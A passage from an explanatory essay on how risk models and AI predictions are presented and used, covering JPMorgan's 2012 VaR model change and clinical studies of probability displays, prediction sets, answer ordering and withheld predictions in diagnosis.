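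The office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. On 16 January the portfolio pushed VaR above both. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank instead of ordering the traders to reduce their positions. The temporary limit would last until the end of the month, by which time the office expected to have a new VaR model. The new model took effect from 27 January.

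| Date in 2012 | VaR under the old model | VaR under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | $132 million | $66 million |
| 6 April | $192 million | $68 million |

The office did not breach its limit again while the new model was in use. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. The Subcommittee concludes that this growth would not have been possible without the new model.

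JPMorgan denied that it changed the model to let the traders take more risk. It said that the work had started in 2011 to prepare for new capital rules, and that the old model was too conservative. The old model probably did overstate the risk of the previous year's positions. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who designed the new model, told the Subcommittee that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR on a single day that year. At a 95% level, losses would be expected to exceed VaR on 12 or 13 of 250 trading days, and if days were independent, the chance of this never happening would be about 3 in a million.

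But that was not evidence that Hagan's replacement was right, and the evidence about motive reflects poorly on the bank. In December 2011 the head of the trading operation sent his superior a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, the measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. More than half of the $13 billion reduction was to come from changing models. In January, a risk officer described the new model in an email as the most important remedy for the breach. Dimon later testified that the model allowed the traders to take more risk and contributed to the losses.

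The model also contained plain mistakes. Hagan had never designed a VaR model, and he had to enter trading data into spreadsheets by hand every day. The bank's inquiry found a calculation error that had probably halved the volatility estimate. The bank's reviewers had identified operational problems before approval and asked for plans to fix them, but the office never completed those plans.

Replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the tail, would not have solved these problems, because that average is only as reliable as the losses used to calculate it. JPMorgan's standard "95% VaR" was already an average of bad days. According to the bank's federal examiner, it was the mean loss on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, or the worst 12.5%. If losses follow a normal curve, that mean is 1.65 standard deviations from the centre, almost exactly where the 95% VaR would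 be.

The bank's failure to lower the limit was a separate mistake. A limit of $95 million sets how much risk the bank will accept as measured by a particular model. If a new model halves the VaR of unchanged positions, the limit must also be halved, to about $47.5 million, to keep the same risk tolerance. JPMorgan told the Subcommittee that someone had recommended reducing the limit to $70 million, but the bank did not do even that. That reduction would hardly have helped, because the new model's figures of $66 million and $68 million were both below $70 million. Under the old model, the April positions were at twice the original limit.

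A single conversion would not have been enough, because the table shows that the new figure was half the old one in January but about a third of it in April, as the portfolio changed. Running the new model alongside the old one for several months, as the bank normally did, would have exposed the widening gap. The bank went back to the old model in May.

Another measure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, did show the danger. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress, at a 99% confidence level. It rose from just under $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion for the positions of 22 February. When the office's chief market risk officer saw the results in early March, he wrote that they looked like "garbage". He later said he meant that they were unreliable.

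The eventual loss of close to $6.3 billion does not prove that the measure was accurate, because a single loss cannot validate a 99% estimate and the traders bought many more derivatives in March. The bank had a better reason to investigate at the time, because its head of model risk had traced the latest $3 billion of the increase to $33 billion of new positions. The head of the trading operation disputed that figure, but the bank could have settled the disagreement from its trading records without using a risk model.

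## Choosing the form in which the probability is shown

If the sepsis tool gives a patient a calibrated probability of 24%, the hospital still has to choose whether the screen shows "24%", "24 of 100 patients like this have sepsis", "24% (17% to 33%)", an amber light or a sentence. These all come from the same model, but they help the reader answer different questions.

"24 of 100 patients like this" is the same proportion as 24%, but it also draws attention to the other 76 patients and makes clear what the number counts. A bare percentage beside a diagnosis can be ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), 12 dermatologists from German university hospitals saw a verdict of melanoma or mole with a confidence percentage, which the researchers had converted from the model's output probability. With only two options, the favoured one always has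 a probability of at least 50%, so a conversion might stretch the 50–100% range to 0–100% or simply multiply the probability by 100. A dermatologist who sees 60% confidence can't tell from the screen whether the probability is 80%, as in the first case, or 60%, as in the second.

A frequency can also mislead, because it suggests that somebody counted 100 such patients, even if the model learned from very few. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, warn against presenting uncertainty from such sparse data to patients as if it were ordinary statistical uncertainty.

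An interval can partly show how much evidence is behind a probability. If 24 of 100 similar patients had sepsis, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 17% to 33%. If 2,400 of 10,000 had it, the interval runs from about 23% to 25%. These intervals describe how well the model's developers know the rate. They don't give a range for the outcome, as an interval for a house price does, because the patient either has sepsis or does not. A doctor who must decide at once whether to give antibiotics should usually act on 24% in both cases. The width matters when someone can narrow it, for instance by calling a specialist who has treated many such patients.

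### One percentage or seven

The largest comparison of displays comes from dermatology. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 readers from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology trainees or general practitioners. The readers diagnosed each image of a pigmented skin lesion first without support and then with one of four kinds of support, choosing each time among three malignant and four benign diagnoses.

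| What the reader saw | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had selected | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often earlier human readers had chosen each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

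The three AI displays used the same network, so differences in the model's skill do not explain the results. The single percentage probably failed because readers had to choose a specific diagnosis, and "84% malignant" does not help them choose between melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and a third kind of malignant lesion. Tschandl and colleagues accept that the malignancy figure could be useful for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. The experiment therefore supports matching the display to the task rather than always showing seven numbers.

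The gallery of similar images left readers the most work because they had to judge which similarities mattered. They took more than three times as long with it and increasingly ignored it as the experiment went on.

Readers responded to the size of the probabilities as well as their order. They were more likely to abandon their first diagnosis when the AI gave its top-ranked diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. When they kept a diagnosis that the AI had not ranked first, it was usually ranked second or third. A display with only the top answer would not have shown them that their own choice was close behind.

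Readers changed their minds more often when they were unsure (37.5% of cases) than when they were confident (14.7%). Experts gained from the AI only when they were unsure. These results are weaker evidence about belief than they seem, because the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly a reader answered and did not ask for a probability.

Showing probabilities did not protect readers from a faulty model. For part of the experiment, the researchers took cases in which the AI favoured the right diagnosis and moved its highest probability to a wrong one chosen at random. Among 155 readers, a median gain in accuracy of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and the change affected readers at every level of experience. This weakens Dratsch's suggestion, made after the mammography experiment, that displaying a probability might reduce automation bias. A probability helps readers to be sceptical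 if it is low when the model is likely to be wrong, but here the researchers had made it high for the wrong diagnosis.

Eleven dermatologists also used the seven probabilities to reassess suspicious lesions that they had previously managed in person, without being told that these were their own past cases. With the AI's output, they switched from cutting out the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no increase in such switches for malignant ones. This suggests that the display can prevent unnecessary surgery, though the numbers are small.

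### Diagnoses and reasons in words

Language models usually present diagnoses in prose, and a list in prose had a much worse result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. None of these formats was designed to show a probability.

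| Form of the advice | Cases in which the AI's first choice was wrong | Change in accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 7 of 20 | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

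The ranges in the last column depend on whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so a radiologist stops considering others. The step-by-step version gives a single line of reasoning, which a radiologist can check against the scan.

This conflicts less with the dermatology result than it seems to, because the two displays differed. Tschandl's seven diagnoses were the only permitted answers, so the display always included the right one, whereas GPT-4's list omitted it in 4 of the 20 cases. The dermatology readers could also see how close the second option was to the first.

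The evidence for step-by-step explanations is promising but not settled, because the list format may not be the only reason for its worse results. The model received different instructions for each of the three formats and therefore made different mistakes. The list had more wrong first choices, and radiologists might have made some of the same errors unaided, but the researchers counted every match with a wrong answer as following the AI. The step-by-step format still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right. But when they included only cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list.

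Explanations also need a separate check. Baydili and colleagues describe a study in which software wrote descriptions of bowel polyps. Agreement with expert descriptions ranged from 0.167 to 0.957 depending on the feature, where 1 is perfect agreement. A doctor could accept a diagnosis because a fluent description mentions a surface feature that the polyp does not have.

Wording that recommends an action may influence readers more than wording that describes a risk. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which prescriptive advice biased decisions more than a description of the predicted outcome did. This suggests that "24% risk of sepsis" leaves more room for judgement than "treat promptly for sepsis".

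### Verdicts during endoscopy

Endoscopists often have only seconds to judge whether a polyp is an adenoma or harmless. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), non-experts were better than experts at telling good AI advice from bad. Experts accepted the AI's incorrect verdicts of "adenoma" more often than non-experts did.

Greater trust in the AI does not explain this. Both groups were slightly more confident in the AI than in themselves, and experts were on average less confident in both. The researchers suggest that experts were more anxious to avoid missing an adenoma and accepted extra false alarms to do so. An expert who puts the probability of an adenoma at 30% after seeing the AI's verdict can therefore accept the verdict while thinking it probably wrong, just as a hospital can set an alert threshold well below 50%. The endoscopist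 cannot show this with a label, but could if the display let them enter a probability.

A display could also show whether the doctor and the AI agree. Baydili and colleagues report a study of real-time polyp diagnosis in which experienced endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and the AI 71.6%. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time. A green tick for agreement would be misleading here, since more than one in five of the agreed diagnoses were wrong.

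AI support may also improve decisions without making doctors more confident. Baydili and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies covering 7,400 very small polyps. AI assistance did not raise the share that doctors diagnosed with high confidence, but it reduced incorrect diagnoses by about 12% (risk ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.98). That evidence was of low certainty. A hospital that judged the tool by endoscopists' reported confidence could have missed the benefit.

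*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examines a similar problem in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet. Earlier research found that endoscopists who use AI perform worse than the AI does alone, for reasons that remain poorly understood. They may be giving the AI's advice too little weight. To find out, researchers need to record both the doctor's confidence and the final decision, as with the chest X-rays in Agarwal's experiment.

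### When a prediction contradicts a clinical trial

In most of these experiments, readers weigh the AI's output only against their own judgement. Hussain and colleagues added a competing source of evidence. They showed 32 physicians 12 versions of an invented patient with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and asked them to choose between two treatments called red and blue. Half the physicians were internal medicine residents, and the rest were 13 trainees and 3 fully qualified specialists in blood diseases and cancer.

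For every version of the patient, the physicians first saw survival curves and side effects from a simulated randomised trial in which the red treatment gave better survival. They then saw the same kinds of charts from a simulated model, labelled "Patient Level", beside the trial results, labelled "Population Level". After that they learned whether the model had been trained on similar patients and how well it had performed elsewhere. At each stage they chose a treatment and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

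| Did the trial's entry criteria fit the patient? | Had the model learned from similar patients? | Model's prediction for red | Physicians who switched after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No survival benefit | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | No survival benefit, worse side effects | 88% |
| No | Yes | No survival benefit | 56% |
| No | Yes | No survival benefit, worse side effects | 72% |
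| No | No | No survival benefit | 72% |

Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a tendency towards automation bias, because most of it happened before the physicians knew anything about the model's quality. That reading is too strong for some of the rows, because a trial result is an average over many patients, and a sound model could reasonably outweigh it for a patient the trial would have excluded. The researchers also invented all the data, so no treatment was correct.

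The last row is more worrying because few physicians acted on a warning about the model. After 23 physicians had switched to blue, all 32 learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients, but only three changed their choice. Their confidence fell, which suggests that they understood the warning. The trial did not fit the patient either, so some may have had no better option, and keeping their choice was not obviously a mistake.

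This experiment measured physicians' confidence as well as whether they agreed with the model. When the model contradicted the trial on survival for a patient who suited both, most physicians followed the model, but their average confidence dropped, so they did not treat its prediction as settled fact. When the model agreed with the trial that red gave better survival but predicted worse side effects, average confidence fell from 7.1 to 6.0. Confidence was highest, at 7.8, when the trial and model agreed completely and physicians had read the information about the model's quality.

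Favourable validation information raised physicians' confidence, but they were largely unable to describe the validation procedures they had read about. Many had little background in machine learning, and the physicians' average comfort with it was 2.2 out of 5 by their own rating. A short statement such as "this model has not been tested on patients with kidney disease" may be more useful than a page of performance figures. It might also have more effect if shown before the prediction, when the physician has not yet made a choice to defend. Hussain and colleagues always showed validation information after the prediction, so their results can't confirm this.

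### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

*When Performance is not Enough* (2022) tested a traffic-light display of a model's risk estimate. Eight physicians predicted which patients would develop an infection within 90 days, with and without the display. It did not improve their performance overall. The four junior physicians did better with it and the four senior ones did worse, but with so few participants, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

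A more recent trial used colour to show how far to trust a piece of advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomised 72 physicians with training in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on every one. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The 2025 Pakistani trial described earlier had a partly similar design, but here every physician faced the errors and the trial compared displays.

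The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a coloured light. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial's registration, as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, explains where the light came from. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each stated how confident they were in the recommendation. The software averaged the three figures and compared the result with ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests:

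- red if the average was below that accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only if the average was 100%

Suppose the test accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, which gives a red light. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 92% average 94%, which gives an orange light. If one model rates the advice at 99%, the light can't be green, even if the other two rate it at 100%.

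The 7.6 points are a difference in score, not in the share of correct diagnoses. According to the copy of the registration at Syfrah (2026), physicians earned 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable one, and smaller amounts for listing plausible alternatives, findings for and against each, and sensible next steps. The score covers all six cases, so if the display made no difference where the advice was correct, the gain on the three cases with flawed advice was about 15 points. A gain of 1.4 points, the lower end of the confidence interval, would be small.

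The cues appeared together, so the trial can't show whether the coloured light, the rating or the reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy improved the scores. It also wasn't designed to measure how certain the advice seemed to physicians. Better scores could mean that physicians checked the advice more carefully, or that they rejected whatever had a red light.

The benefit depends on how many of the wrong recommendations get a red light. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that physicians without a light notice 50 of these errors. With the light, they check red cases carefully and notice 90% of the errors there, but they check the others less carefully and notice only 20%.

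| Errors with a red light | Errors noticed among red cases | Errors noticed among the rest | Total noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| 30 of 100 | 27 | 14 | 41 |

At these invented rates, the light has to flag at least 43 of the 100 errors to help. If it flags fewer, physicians would do better without it, because they have less reason to check advice when the light isn't red. This threshold doesn't account for the harm from red lights on correct advice. If there are many, physicians will learn to ignore them, as they do with drug alerts.

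The errors in the trial were probably easier to detect than errors in practice, because the researchers introduced them deliberately and GPT-5.1 was rating text that differed from what it had written. In ordinary use, the model produces the wrong recommendation itself and may well rate it highly. Using Claude and Gemini as well gives some protection against this. But if all three models learned the same mistaken association from similar medical texts, they will agree on the wrong diagnosis and the light will be orange or green.

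Averaging doesn't solve the calibration problem either. If all three models routinely output 95% and the benchmark accuracy is 90%, every recommendation gets an orange light, including the wrong ones. Before using such a display, a hospital should collect real errors ChatGPT has made on cases like the hospital's own and count how many get a red light.

### Sets of diagnoses with a chosen error rate

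Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set, whose length depends on the case. The set contains every diagnosis that the model cannot exclude at a chosen error rate. If a hospital accepts an error rate of 10%, the sets should contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients, and this percentage is called the coverage.

The method needs past cases that have known diagnoses and that the developers did not use to train the model. The example below uses 100 such cases.

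1. For each case, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The result is the error score. If the model gave the true diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. Put the 100 scores in order from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the coverage by the number of cases plus one, and round up. Here 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, so take the 91st smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose error score would be 0.85 or less. That means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

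The table applies this rule to four invented patients with skin lesions, using seven possible diagnoses.

| Patient | Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mole 92%, melanoma 5%, others 3% in total | Mole |
| B | Melanoma 48%, mole 30%, benign keratosis 17%, others 5% in total | Melanoma, mole, benign keratosis |
| C | Mole 86%, melanoma 10%, others 4% in total | Mole |
| D | About 14% for each of the seven | Empty |

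Patient B's longer set shows that the model is uncertain. Patient D's set is empty because none of the seven diagnoses reaches 15%, although it looks like a fault. The software needs to show a message such as "no diagnosis stands out", because a doctor could take a blank space to mean that nothing is wrong.

The reason for the 91st score is simple. Once the new patient's true diagnosis is known, that patient has an error score too, which makes 101 scores in all. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 100, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order (leaving ties aside). The set contains the true diagnosis whenever the new score is among the 91 smallest. The chance of that is

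91 / 101 = 90.1%

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A poor model still reaches 90% coverage, but with longer, less useful sets. The argument does assume that the new patients resemble the old ones. If the hospital opens a clinic for a group missing from the 100 cases, coverage there could be far lower.

The 90% is also an average over the possible collections of 100 past cases, but a hospital has only one collection. Its cases may by chance have been unusually easy, which makes the cut-off too strict. With 100 cases, the true coverage will be between about 84% and 95% for roughly 19 hospitals in 20. More cases would narrow that range.

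The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have typical lesions, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 of them (95%). The other 100 have unusual lesions, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for only 45. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised, but a patient with an unusual lesion has less than an even chance of getting a set that includes the right diagnosis. Sets with a single diagnosis can also be right less than 90% of the time. If 400 patients get a single diagnosis and it is right for 320 of them, while the sets for the other 600 contain the true diagnosis 580 times, overall coverage is still 90%. A doctor who assumes that a single diagnosis, such as "Mole", is 90% certain would then be wrong twice as often as expected.

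The model gives patient C a 10% chance of melanoma, but the prediction set contains only "Mole". If missing a melanoma is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is 5% and this patient should have one. The 90% target counts every omitted diagnosis equally, whether it is a melanoma or a harmless blemish. Hospitals should therefore not assume that diagnoses outside a prediction set are safe to ignore.

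They can partly correct this by setting a separate cut-off for melanoma, using only past patients who had it. The sets would then include melanoma for about 90% of the patients who have it. A 90% target requires at least nine past melanomas, and a 99% target requires at least 99. Such a guarantee is most valuable for rare and dangerous diseases, but it is also hardest to get for them because there are few past cases.

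In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists shown a list of five diagnoses often chose the first one when it was wrong. A prediction set is also a list, so it could mislead in the same way, and at 90% coverage it omits the right diagnosis for one patient in ten. But its length varies, so a long set might serve as a warning, which a fixed list of five could not. Showing the probabilities beside the diagnoses would preserve what helped the dermatology readers, and adding "other: 10%" would remind the reader that the list may be incomplete.

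The same method turns a point forecast into an interval. The lender from the first section could take 100 recent sales and work out by what percentage each price missed its forecast. For 80% coverage, it would use the 81st smallest error, because 0.8 × 101 = 80.8, which rounds up to 81. If that error is 7.5%, a forecast of $400,000 becomes $370,000 to $430,000. Using percentages makes the range wider for expensive houses, so a forecast of $1 million becomes $925,000 to $1,075,000. But if the whole market falls after the lender collects the 100 sales, new sales will no longer resemble them. Many prices could then fall below their intervals together, just when the lender most needs the intervals to be accurate.

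### Fan charts

An economic forecast usually covers several dates, and the uncertainty is greater for later dates. The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts in 1996. A fan chart continues the line of past inflation into the future as a set of shaded bands. The darkest band covers the most likely outcomes, the lighter bands cover less likely ones, and the fan widens towards later dates. If the fan covers 90% of outcomes, inflation in any quarter should fall outside the shading one time in ten.

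The bands need not be symmetrical. The Bank used a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at the most likely value. Suppose that value is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the lower half and 1.5 points for the upper half. The chance that inflation falls below 2% is

1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%

so there is a 60% chance that it exceeds 2%. The average of all possible outcomes is about 2.4%. An analyst who takes the centre of the darkest band and enters 2% in a spreadsheet has chosen a figure that inflation will probably exceed. The chart contains the information needed to avoid this mistake, but in the form of a slightly wider band on one side, which is easy to overlook.

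Readers can also read too much into inflation leaving the fan. Inflation has a 10% chance of falling outside it in each quarter, so the chance of staying inside for all 12 quarters is well below 90%. If the quarters were independent, it would be 28%. The true figure is higher because forecast errors tend to persist from one quarter to the next, but leaving the fan once in three years is still weak evidence against the forecast.

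A fan chart gives a good impression of how uncertain a forecast is, but it is less helpful to someone who has to act when inflation passes a particular level. Suppose a pension fund will need extra cash if inflation exceeds 4%. With the distribution above, the chance is about 11%, but nobody could read that number from the shading. The sentence "there is an 11% chance that inflation will exceed 4%" would be more useful to the fund's managers. Similarly, a dermatologist deciding on a biopsy may need only the probability of malignancy. The whole fan is more useful to an economist who is comparing several policies and does not yet know which inflation level will matter.

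## Deciding when to show a prediction and when to withhold it

A hospital with a tool for reading chest X-rays can display the tool's probability as soon as the image opens, or only after the radiologist has recorded her own. It can display the probability every time or only when she asks for it. It can also withhold the probability in cases where the tool is likely to mislead her. Each of these choices can change how she uses the output of the same model.

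### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. Suppose a radiologist would put the probability of pneumonia at 10% on her own, and the AI gives 50%. If she sees the AI's figure last, she might move up from 10% to 25%. If she sees it first, she might start from 50%, find less on the image than she expected and come down only to 35%. If she recommends treatment above 30%, she would recommend it only when she saw the AI's figure first, even though she has the same evidence both times.

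An accurate AI should raise her 10% estimate, so moving towards the AI isn't a bias in itself. The bias in this example is the gap between 25% and 35%, which an experiment can measure only by varying the order.

Recording a first judgement also lets a hospital count later how often the tool turned wrong answers into right ones and right ones into wrong ones, as researchers do in trials. The final answers alone don't show whether a radiologist agreed with the tool or gave way to it. The record also shows where extra time would be useful. In the earlier example of 100 scans, only the radiologist was right on 10 and only the tool was right on 15. A second look at those 25 could change her score, but a second look at the 70 they both got right could not improve it.

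Asking a radiologist for her own estimate before showing her the AI's protects her from the AI's mistakes. The main drawback is that it takes longer, but her estimate can also become an anchor. If she has committed herself to 10%, she may be reluctant to go as high as 40%, even if good evidence supports the AI's prediction.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians AI suggestions before and after they gave their own answers. The 70 American physicians each had an hour for up to six written cases and used GPT-4 with long instructions for joint diagnosis. One group pasted each case into the system and saw its suggestions before answering. The other answered first, using conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted in the case with their answers and could revise them.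 The system gave a ranked list of diagnoses without probabilities, suggested next steps, and could compare its reasoning with the physician's.

| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score before seeing the AI's output | Not measured | 75% |
| Average final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The scores cover all of a physician's reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The three-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

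This is some evidence for showing the AI's output first, but only when the AI diagnoses more accurately than the physicians. The system averaged 87% on its own, so anything that made physicians rely on it more, including anchoring, would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not plant errors in its output, so we can't tell from the trial which order better protects physicians when the system is wrong.

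Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output seemed fairly willing to change their answers. Their first answers had a perfect score for diagnosis and next steps in 61 of 146 cases. They improved their score in 52 of the other 85. Their score fell in 12 cases. No group took a second look without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 hardly improved physicians' scores, perhaps because the physicians asked it poor questions. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but showed every physician how to paste in the full case. They attribute the larger gains in their trial to the system's design, though greater familiarity with AI may also have contributed, since 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs.

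When the physician's judgement was recorded first, the model unexpectedly anchored on it, despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A physician who takes such agreement as a second opinion is counting her own opinion twice. The remedy is to save her answer where the model can't read it and send the model only the case.

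Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that would add 19 to 31 minutes. The two groups' times are not strictly comparable, because the system was meant to show the physician-first group a comparison of both sets of diagnoses automatically, while the other group could choose whether to see it. The automatic display failed in 10% of cases. A radiologist who only clicks on a probability before seeing the AI's figure should need much less time than a physician who writes out three diagnoses and the evidence for each.

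### Estimates made in a hurry

Even a few seconds can matter to someone with a long list of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how time pressure affects the use of AI advice. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

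The percentage is an estimate of the share of tumour cells in the image, not the probability of a diagnosis. It is still used for a yes-or-no decision, because one method of sequencing tumour DNA needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the decision threshold. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to the right side. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones even though the AI reduced the average error. This can happen because moving an estimate from 60% to 45% when the true probability is 40% makes it much more accurate without changing the decision, while moving one from 27% to 23% can reverse the decision.

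The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so the share of misleading advice that experts followed must have been higher. But people's estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal from one reading to the next. Some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold without the AI, and the experiment had no second round without it, so we can't tell how many.

These harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. However, with so few cases and such varied errors, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

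There is better evidence that experts relied on the AI more when hurried. In a model of how they formed their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as stronger anchoring, but it may also have been sensible, because the average error under time pressure was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. The AI's estimate was on the screen from the start of every assisted reading. The experiment did not compare this with showing the estimate later, so it cannot distinguish anchoring from a reasonable response to useful advice.

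The experts were also more confident with the AI (3.6 on a five-point scale) than without it (3.3), and they tended to rely on it more for estimates they were more confident in. A department that removed the AI from its busiest shifts might avoid some of the errors the AI causes, but these results suggest that average accuracy would fall.

### Predictions on request

If the AI's output appears only when a professional asks for it, those who are sure of their answer save time and avoid being misled. Agarwal's and Tschandl's experiments support this, since in both the AI tended to help experts who had been unsure rather than confident ones.

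If a prediction is shown only on request, people who are confident and wrong will not ask for it. Suppose a radiologist is confident about 800 of 1,000 scans and gets 95% of them right, making 40 errors. She is unsure about the other 200 and gets 65% right, making 70 errors. If she consults the AI only when unsure, it can correct at most 70 of her 110 errors. Whether showing it every time would be better depends on how many of the other 40 errors it would correct and how many of her 760 confident, correct readings it would lead her to change.

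None of the trials described here compared showing predictions automatically with showing them only on request. Physicians in the 2025 Pakistani trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, but no group saw its advice automatically. For some tools, the choice is obvious. A sepsis alert is meant to reach a doctor who has not thought of sepsis, so showing it only on request would be of little use.

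A hospital could also record the radiologist's judgement first and show the AI's only if the two differ by more than a set amount. This would flag some of the confident errors without interrupting her on every scan. The AI's output would then become a kind of alert, so the hospital would have to set the threshold high enough to avoid alert fatigue.

### Withholding predictions that are likely to mislead

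With selective prediction, the tool withholds some predictions whether or not the professional wants to see them. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as she would have without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* reports a trial of this assumption led by Jabbour, whose earlier experiment tested biased predictions.

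The 259 participants worked in hospitals in nine American states. As in the earlier trial, they read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none. They decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

Each clinician decided three cases alone and then six with the AI, which scored each condition from 0 to 100. Half of the six cases had at least one misleading prediction. Some clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the software replaced the misleading ones with the message "the model defers to you", but still showed the patient's other scores. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message was not evidence for or against the condition.

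The table covers only the conditions with misleading predictions. Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows are not exactly consistent with each other.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

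Withholding the misleading predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. So the assumption that clinicians will behave as if there were no tool when a prediction is withheld appears to be wrong, at least for missed treatments.

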